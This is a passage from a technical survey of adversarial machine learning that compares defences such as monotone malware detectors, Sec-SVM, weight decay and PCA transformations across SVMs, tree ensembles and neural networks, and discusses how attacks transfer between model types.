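Even M6's lead might not come from the costs, because M6 also used the better search for the worst placement, while its rivals used the four cases. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not train trees with equal budgets and the better search on the spam data. The limits also need tuning, because wider limits often made the trees easier to evade.

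The absolute attack costs are also modest. All features run from 0 to 1, so an attack cost of 0.106 equals changing one easily altered feature by about 11% of its range. M6 makes more than three times as many errors on unaltered tweets as ordinary trees do. The weights are expert judgements rather than prices, and nobody checked them by altering real accounts.

### Detectors whose score never falls

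If attackers can only add features, a defender can do without a budget. A classifier is monotone if adding features can never lower its malware score:

$$x'_j \ge x_j \text{ for every } j \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x') \ge f(x).$$

If a monotone detector flags a piece of malware, it will still flag it whatever the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows the whole model. The side effects of those additions don't change this, because they are additions too. A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights is negative, which a designer can ensure by setting Sec-SVM's lower bounds to zero. A tree ensemble is monotone if no tree's output falls when a feature rises, and some boosting packages can enforce this during training.

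Incer, Theodorides and colleagues applied monotonic classification to boosted trees for Windows malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro report in *More Is Never Less* (2026) that the detection rate fell by about 13%. Pierazzi and colleagues say the approach also had a high rate of false positives and needed time-consuming manual feature selection.

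The loss arises because no feature can lower an app's score in a monotone detector. If a benign app has all the features of some piece of malware and a few more, its score must be at least as high, so the detector cannot flag the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of Android malware when they used a vocabulary of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when they used every string in the apps. Describing each app in more detail therefore reduces the loss.

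Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one after a suitable transformation of its features. They also warn that the features must never decrease when the attacker adds something. Histograms usually break this rule. For example, if 5 of a program's 10 calls are suspicious, adding 10 harmless calls lowers their share from 50% to 25%, and a monotone classifier that uses this share offers no protection.

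The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove features, or malware that the detector already misses. Pierazzi and colleagues also note that an attacker could start with a benign app and add as little malicious code as possible, but they leave this for future work.

### A 2026 test on Android malware

Herzog and colleagues compared ordinary, hardened and monotone detectors on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, then retrained them each month with an analyst's labels for the 400 new apps whose classification was least certain. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could make up to 100 additions to each app, chosen from 33,280 options. Data on how each addition affects the features, including side effects, came from earlier work, such as a paper by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) that extends the study by Pierazzi and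 colleagues. The test is much closer to real changes than an L0 budget, although Herzog and colleagues did not build the altered apps.

The table gives F1 scores in percent and the share of detected malware that evaded each detector after being altered. The blind attacker made additions at random, while the informed attacker knew the model and chose the most damaging ones. In the last column, the informed attacker's altered apps were also included in the monthly retraining.

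| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded, blind | Evaded, informed | F1, retrained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 30.5 | 67% | 100% | 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 69% | 100% | 5.5 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 79% | 100% | 7.5 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 68% | 100% | 9.1 |
| Large-spread forest | 24.2 | 88% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Monotone linear | 23.6 | 0% | 0% | 23.6 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 0% | 23.9 |

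Neither defence designed to resist changes within a limited distance helped against 100 additions. Sec-SVM did no better than the plain SVM, even against the blind attacker. The large-spread forest keeps thresholds in different trees far apart so that verification is fast, but this works poorly with yes-or-no features. No two trees can share such a feature without breaking the spacing rule, so Herzog and colleagues had to use just 11 trees with separate sets of features.

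The zeros for the monotone detectors follow from their definition, so the F1 scores are more informative. Monotonicity reduced the linear detector's F1 score by 23% and the boosted trees' by 37%, which are heavy losses when there is no attack. When the attacker altered every piece of malware, however, the monotone boosted trees scored 23.9, while the ordinary ones scored 9.1 even after retraining on the altered apps.

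Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, avoids much of the loss. It is a neural network that reads every string in an app, keeps the strongest value for each internal signal and combines these values with non-negative weights. Its F1 score of 38.4 matches the ordinary random forest's, and adding content to an app cannot lower its malware score. The same network scored 48.1 without the monotone final layer, so robustness still lowers the F1 score. Part of MalSets' advantage comes from reading all the strings, while the SVMs and trees had only 10,000 features. With 100,000 features, the monotone boosted trees improved to 28.2.

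### Does a higher cost for attackers still help?

Supporters of Sec-SVM can argue that no detector stops every attacker and that making attackers do more work is worthwhile. Melis and colleagues note that adding many features may be difficult and is not always feasible. A defender could also ignore features from code that never runs, forcing the attacker into riskier changes. Pierazzi and colleagues themselves doubt that an earlier attack tool, which tended to break apps after about ten changes, could have evaded Sec-SVM. Herzog and colleagues' test does not show whether Sec-SVM makes attackers do more work, because it reports results for up to 100 additions and not how many are needed to evade each detector.

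The argument that these defences help by making evasion harder is sound for attackers who work by hand or with poor tools, but much weaker once someone has built a good tool. Evading the defence then takes only a little more computing time per app, and other malware authors can use the same tool. Pierazzi and colleagues call this prospect "adversarial-malware as a service".

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of when Sec-SVM is worth using, assuming that every app on which the tool crashed remains detected. If all malware authors use the weaker attack, Sec-SVM catches about 805 of the 5,952 malicious apps and the plain SVM about 560. If none do, Sec-SVM catches 4,108 and the plain SVM 5,330. Sec-SVM therefore catches more malware overall only if more than about 83% of it has gone through the tool. This estimate may understate Sec-SVM's value, because the two detectors may have had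 different false-positive rates and Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of Sec-SVM's lower accuracy to minor problems in training their version. Fixing the tool's bugs would raise the 83% threshold, because it would remove most of the 245 extra detections that Sec-SVM achieves under attack.

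## Why a defence for one model type does not carry over to another

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) surveys earlier defences and classifies the SVM penalties of Russu and colleagues and the tree methods of Kantchelian and colleagues as "classifier-specific". It says that such defences "do not readily generalize across classifiers", but gives little evidence for this. The study it cites is about neural networks, and the paper's only test of a defence taken from another model type was to train linear SVMs on adversarial images.

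A defence may rely on parts that another model type lacks, so it cannot be applied there. Or it may be applicable but give no protection against adversarial examples. The difference matters in practice because a defender can easily deploy a method that runs normally but has no effect.

### Penalties need weights, and split rules need thresholds

A linear classifier's score changes in proportion to how far an input moves in a given direction, so it halves when an attacker has covered half the distance to the boundary. A tree's score does not show how close an input is to the boundary. For example, if a tree has one split at 0.5 and outputs −1 below it and +1 above it, inputs at 0.1 and 0.49 both score −1, but their attack distances are 0.4 and 0.01. If a penalty shrinks the outputs to −0.1 and +0.1, both distances stay the same.

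A defender can use such a penalty, and XGBoost has one built in. The penalty affects which splits XGBoost picks because it is part of each split's score. But that score does not depend on how close the points lie to the threshold, so the penalty does not favour thresholds that lie farther from the points.

A limit on leaf values can still help if it evens out the trees' votes. Suppose three trees each test a different feature and vote 3, 1 and 1. An attacker who reverses the first vote turns a total of 5 into −1. If the limit makes every vote 1, the attacker has to reverse two of them. The infinity-norm SVM applies the same idea to weights. Evening out the votes helps only against attackers who can change few features. If every feature is 0.01 away from its threshold, an L-infinity attacker needs a change of 0.01 with or without the limit.

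In one special case, the SVM penalties carry over to trees exactly. If every feature is 0 or 1 and every tree is a stump, the ensemble is a linear classifier. A stump that outputs −0.2 when a feature is absent and 0.6 when it is present computes $-0.2 + 0.8x$, so it gives that feature a weight of 0.8. A bound on each feature's total weight then works as it does in Sec-SVM. In deeper trees, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the equivalence no longer holds.

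Tree methods are harder to move to SVMs. Worst-case split rules choose a threshold on a single feature, and large-spread training keeps thresholds apart, but an SVM has no such thresholds. The integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues has a variable for every leaf, whereas an SVM has no leaves and its score varies continuously. A linear SVM does not need the program anyway, since a short formula gives its smallest attack distance.

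Adversarial boosting is easier to adapt because attacking a model and training on the results does not require trees. Bhagoji and colleagues tried this on a linear SVM for handwritten digits, adding attacked images to the training data at intervals. The effect on robustness was "extremely limited". They suggest that the effectiveness of this kind of training depends on a model's capacity, or its ability to fit complicated boundaries.

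Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Galloway and colleagues had much more success with logistic regression, which also has a linear boundary. They trained it to tell 3s from 7s on images with L-infinity changes of 0.25 per pixel. It then correctly classified about 96% of unaltered images and 71% of attacked ones. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 1% of attacked images.

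The choice of distance probably explains much of the difference. Bhagoji and colleagues tested with L2 attacks, and the standard SVM already penalises the L2 norm of its weights, so retraining on those attacks added little. Training on L-infinity attacks limits the L1 norm, which standard training does not penalise. The gain was narrow, though, because an attacker could reduce the retrained model's accuracy to chance by setting a few well-chosen pixels to white.

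### Weight decay in a neural network

Neural networks have weights, so a defender can apply the standard SVM's penalty directly to those weights. This is called weight decay and is commonly used to reduce overfitting. It may or may not limit an attacker the way it does in a linear SVM.

A network works in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For a linear classifier this is just the dual norm of the weights. For a network with $M$ layers, Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, give the bound

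$$L \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{M} \lVert W^{(l)} \rVert,$$

where $\lVert W^{(l)} \rVert$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch a change. They argue that weight decay protects a network by reducing this bound.

The bound can be far too high, for example for a network that computes $10\max(0, x_0) + 10\max(0, x_1)$. Each hidden unit takes one input, and the second layer adds the units' outputs. The table gives two ways to build this network.

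| Weights, first layer | Weights, second layer | Sum of squared weights | Product of norms | True constant (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 202 | 100.5 | 14.1 |
| 3.16 and 3.16 | 3.16 and 3.16 | 40 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the first version, the product is seven times too high because no single change can get the largest stretch from both layers. The first layer stretches $x_0$ most, while the second stretches the other unit most. Weight decay pushes the network towards the second version because its squared weights add up to less. Moving to that version cuts the bound by a factor of seven but does not change any output, so the network is exactly as easy to attack as before.

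ReLUs loosen the bound further. A network that computes $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, but the product of its norms is 2, because the norms include both units even though only one is active at a time. Such overestimates multiply with depth, so a factor of 2 at each of ten layers would make the bound about 1,000 times too high.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that, with several classes, an L1 penalty on the weights overestimates the damage an attacker can do. It assumes that the attacker can push every class's score in its worst direction at once, which a single change to the input rarely does. Hidden layers make the overestimate worse. In their experiments on digits, adversarial training with changes of 0.25 per pixel reduced the error under a one-step gradient attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient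 of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data, and smaller penalties brought no benefit.

Galloway and colleagues object that the case against weight decay rests on one data point, and that it is unclear how long the network trained or whether its training included adversarial examples. In their own experiment, they trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked it with L-infinity changes. For budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy under attack. For larger budgets, the network without weight decay did better, but its accuracy was only about 15%.

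Weight decay also helped a small network tell 8s from 9s under attack in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019). It reduced the error from about a third to about a fifth at an L2 budget of 1, and from 90% to about 75% at a budget of 2.

Abuduweili and Liu report the largest gain. For a four-layer digit-recognition network, they measured the share of test images that a verifier could prove safe from any L2 change of up to 1. Strong weight decay raised this share from 58% to 84%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.0%. The verified shares are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so some of the rise may reflect tighter proofs rather than greater robustness.

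The Lipschitz constant is a poor guide to robustness. Abduweili and Liu estimated it at 89.5 for a three-layer network and 87.0 for a four-layer network with moderate weight decay, but the verifier proved 81% of images safe for the three-layer network and only 68% for the four-layer one. Galloway and colleagues had already pointed out that multiplying a network's output by a positive number changes its Lipschitz constant but not its decisions.

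They also explain why weight decay and adversarial training have different effects. As in a linear classifier, weight decay works by rescaling the loss. Adversarial training acts on the slope near each training point instead. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the worst L2 change of size $\varepsilon$ reduces it to roughly

$$p_y(x) - \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x\, p_y(x) \rVert_2.$$

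Training on adversarial examples penalises a neural network for steep slopes near the training data, but the network can stay steep elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network can be flat around each training point and still give those points different outputs. A linear model can't do this because its slope is the same everywhere.

Weight decay also helps small networks, at least against small changes to the input. But it no longer has an exact link to the attack distance, and a defender can find out how much it helps only by testing.

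### The same training goal, with a different attack for each model

The aim of worst-case training does carry over. For any classifier $f$, a defender can try to solve

$$\min_{f} \; \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\bigl(f(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Nothing here refers to weights or thresholds. The inner maximum is an attack, however, and how to compute it depends on the model.

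| Model | How training handles the worst case | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | formula with the dual norm | exact |
| Gaussian-kernel classifier | straight-line approximation of the score | approximate |
| Boosted stumps, L-infinity | separate search for each feature | exact |
| Deeper boosted trees | worst reachable leaf of each tree | upper bound on the loss |
| Neural network | steps along the gradient | best-effort |

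In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey hardened three types of model by adding adversarial examples to the training data. For a small neural network, they generated the examples with a one-step gradient attack. Training on them raised the network's robustness index (average accuracy across attack budgets) by 0.08 to 0.12 and reduced its ordinary accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. For trees, they had to use a random search instead, and the results were mixed.

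Even with the right kind of attack, the settings may not carry over. A ten-step gradient attack is normally stronger than a one-step attack, but here it did less damage to the neural network. On the phishing data, the index was 0.725 under ten steps and 0.610 under one. Each step moved a feature by 0.01, so ten steps could change it by at most 0.1, although the budget went up to 0.3. Rajhans and Khawarey traced the problem to the step size by varying it.

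Defences that constrain the classifier's behaviour, rather than its parameters, avoid some of these difficulties. For example, linear, boosted-tree and neural malware detectors each need their own way to enforce monotonicity, but all three then have the same guarantee that adding content to a detected file cannot make it evade detection.

### Transforming the data

Bhagoji and colleagues wanted a defence that would work for many models, so they changed the data rather than the models. Their method multiplies every training input by a matrix $B$ and trains an ordinary classifier on the results. It multiplies new inputs by the same matrix before classifying them. In the main tests, the attacker knew the whole system, including $B$.

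For a linear SVM, this is a weight penalty in another form. Training on the transformed data penalises $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u \rVert_2^2$, where $u$ holds the weights on the transformed features. The weights on the original features are $w = B^{\mathsf T} u$, so if $B$ is invertible, the penalty equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^{\mathsf T} (B^{\mathsf T} B)^{-1} w.$$

(The paper has $B B^{\mathsf T}$ in place of $B^{\mathsf T} B$, which is correct for symmetric matrices but not in general.) For example, dividing one feature by 10 makes the penalty on its weight 100 times as large. A single decision tree would not be affected, because training would divide that feature's thresholds by 10.

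The main transformation they tested was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the top few. A linear classifier can use a direction with little variation only by giving it a large weight, which an attacker can exploit. In the earlier data set with one stray point, the SVM with $C = 100$ relied on such a direction, and the clean points' attack distance fell to 0.10. Keeping only one PCA direction removes the second feature almost exactly. The SVM then misclassifies the stray point, and the attack distance returns to about 1.

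The table gives the results against attackers who knew about the defence. The last column shows how many times larger a change had to be to fool the classifier on 60% of inputs.

| Data | Classifier | Attack | Directions kept | Accuracy without PCA | Accuracy with PCA | Increase in change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | linear SVM | exact, L2 | 80 of 784 | 91.5% | 90.6% | 6 times |
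| Phone motion sensors | linear SVM | exact, L2 | 70 of 561 | 96.7% | 94.4% | 1.5 times |
| Digits | small neural network | one gradient step, L2 | 40 of 784 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.5 times |
| Digits | small neural network | one gradient step, L-infinity | 40 of 784 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 2.2 times |
| Digits | small neural network | optimisation, L2 | 40 of 784 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.7 times |

The defence works on both types of model, but the sixfold gain for the SVM partly reflects how fragile the SVM was without it. An L2 change of 0.5 fooled the SVM on 99% of the digits without PCA, while a change of 0.95 fooled it on half of them with PCA. The optimisation attack fooled the network without PCA on about 65% of digits with a change of 1, so the protected SVM was only about as hard to evade as the unprotected network.

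A defence's effect also depends on the data. On the motion-sensor readings, the linear SVM gained no more robustness than the network did on digits, and it lost more accuracy. The network's gains are less certain than the SVM's because the attacks on the network were best-effort.

PCA gave only a marginal gain on a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Bhagoji and colleagues think that PCA removes some of the local information these networks use. They also tried a softer transformation that keeps every direction but enlarges those with more variation. Under the L2 gradient step, it increased the change needed to fool the small network by a factor of 1.7, slightly more than PCA did, and it reduced accuracy by only 0.15 points.

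The PCA experiments did not include trees. A tree ensemble can train on PCA-transformed data, but each leaf then covers a box aligned with the principal components, which is tilted relative to the original features. The exact methods for L0, L1 and L-infinity would not work unchanged, because they handle each original feature separately. PCA also does not keep split thresholds away from the data, so there is little reason to expect trees to gain as the SVM did.

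### Attacks that transfer between model types

Attacks often transfer from one type of model to another more easily than defences do. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five kinds of classifier on images of handwritten digits, attacked each one and tested the altered images on the others. A linear SVM misclassified 91% of the images made to fool logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87%.

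The tree was the easiest target, with error rates from 47% to 89% depending on which model the attack was made for. A convolutional network was the hardest, with rates from 0.8% to 38%. A majority vote of all five classifiers was wrong on up to 44% of the images, so combining model types gave limited protection. These ranges cover attacks of different strengths, because the attacks made for the tree changed the images about a tenth as much as those made for the SVM, the network and logistic regression.

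An attacker may not need to know what type of model the target is. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries each to image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and trained a logistic regression model on each classifier's answers. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the images they altered to fool these substitute models, and Google's misclassified 89%.

Demontis and colleagues worked out what makes an attack transfer. Let $\nabla \ell$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and $\nabla \hat{\ell}$ the same gradient for the attacker's substitute. A small L2 attack of size $\varepsilon$, computed on the substitute, raises the target's loss by about

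$$\varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla \ell \rVert_2 \, \cos(\nabla \hat{\ell}, \nabla \ell).$$

The first factor is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack. The second is how closely the target's gradient points in the same direction as the substitute's. The third, which does not appear in the formula, is how much the substitute's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on a different sample of data. If that loss varies a lot, the attack is likely to exploit quirks of the substitute that the target does not share.

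For linear classifiers, the formula is exact. Hsu and colleagues prove that an L2 attack of size $\eta$ on weights $\hat{w}$ lowers the value of $y f(x)$ for another classifier with weights $w$ by

$$\eta \, \lVert w \rVert_2 \cos(w, \hat{w}).$$

The two earlier classifiers with weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. An attack on the first changes only one feature. Lowering the second classifier's score from 2 to 0 this way takes an L2 change of 2, while a direct attack needs only 1. Anyone who tested the second classifier only with attacks made for the first would think it twice as robust as it is.

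Demontis and colleagues tested transfer on images of 8s and 9s, training the substitutes and the targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. The table lists the targets' error rates in percent for an L2 budget of 2. A weak penalty on the SVM means $C = 100$ and a strong one means $C = 0.01$.

| Attack computed on | SVM, weak penalty | SVM, strong penalty | Network, no weight decay | Network, weight decay | Random forest |
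|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, weak penalty | 27 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 49 |
| SVM, strong penalty | 80 | 70 | 68 | 59 | 56 |
| Network, no weight decay | 65 | 49 | 60 | 46 | 54 |
| Network, weight decay | 75 | 63 | 67 | 58 | 56 |
| The target itself | 100 | 79 | 90 | 73 | – |

Regularisation made the SVM and the network harder to attack, but it also made them better substitutes for computing attacks on other models. Attacks computed on the strongly penalised SVM caused an average error rate of 69% across the study's twelve targets, compared with 22% for the weakly penalised one. A strong penalty makes the loss smoother and less dependent on the particular training images, so the attack relies on patterns that other models have also learned. Avoiding regularisation would not prevent such attacks, since attackers can train a regularised substitute themselves.

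The forest's error rate was close to 50% whichever substitute the attacker used, and nearly as high with half the budget. Demontis and colleagues found that one tree tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this somewhere in each tree, even though it was aimed at a different model.

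On Android malware, where the attacker could add only a limited number of features, forests were much harder to evade with transferred attacks. Demontis and colleagues explain that changing a few features is unlikely to affect every tree. However, an exact L0 attack can search for the few features that matter to a particular ensemble, so this result does not show that forests resist sparse attacks in general.

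### Testing a defended model with transferred attacks

The strongest possible attack on a defended model does at least as much damage as any attack computed on another model. If a transferred attack does more damage than a direct one, the direct attack has failed to find some inputs that fool the model. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues had an error rate of 17.9% under a direct attack, but 19.6% on images made to fool the original, undefended network. Its error under the worst attack was therefore at least 19.6%, and probably higher, because both attacks took only one step.

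Testing a model with attacks built on a separately trained substitute is most useful where the model's own gradients are misleading or absent, as with narrow-kernel SVMs and tree ensembles. It is also useful after adversarial training of any model with gradients. Galloway and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on attacks seemed to learn to weaken those attacks rather than withstand strong ones. The substitute does not have this defect, so attacks built on it may still succeed.

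Transferred attacks are not enough to test a defence, because a defence can change the gradient's direction without moving the boundary much further away. With PCA in front of the digit SVM, an attacker who used an undefended copy needed a change about 25 times as large as before, while one who knew about the PCA needed a change only 6 times as large. The first test alone would therefore overestimate the improvement by a factor of about four.

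Hsu and colleagues show that the error rates of two classifiers on any set of altered inputs differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the classifiers disagree. This limits how much protection switching to a different model can give. They use the result to compare decision trees, but the proof works for any two classifiers. If an attack fools an SVM on 95% of inputs and a tree disagrees with the SVM on 30% of them, the tree must be wrong on at least 65%.

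Hsu and colleagues listed every change within the budget that fooled the most accurate sparse tree, then tried these changes on other trees of similar accuracy. Trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed more from the attacked tree's were usually harder to fool. They also cite a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which attacks transferred better when the attacker computed them on a more diverse set of substitute models. Testers who use a single substitute may therefore miss attacks that they would find with a set of different models.
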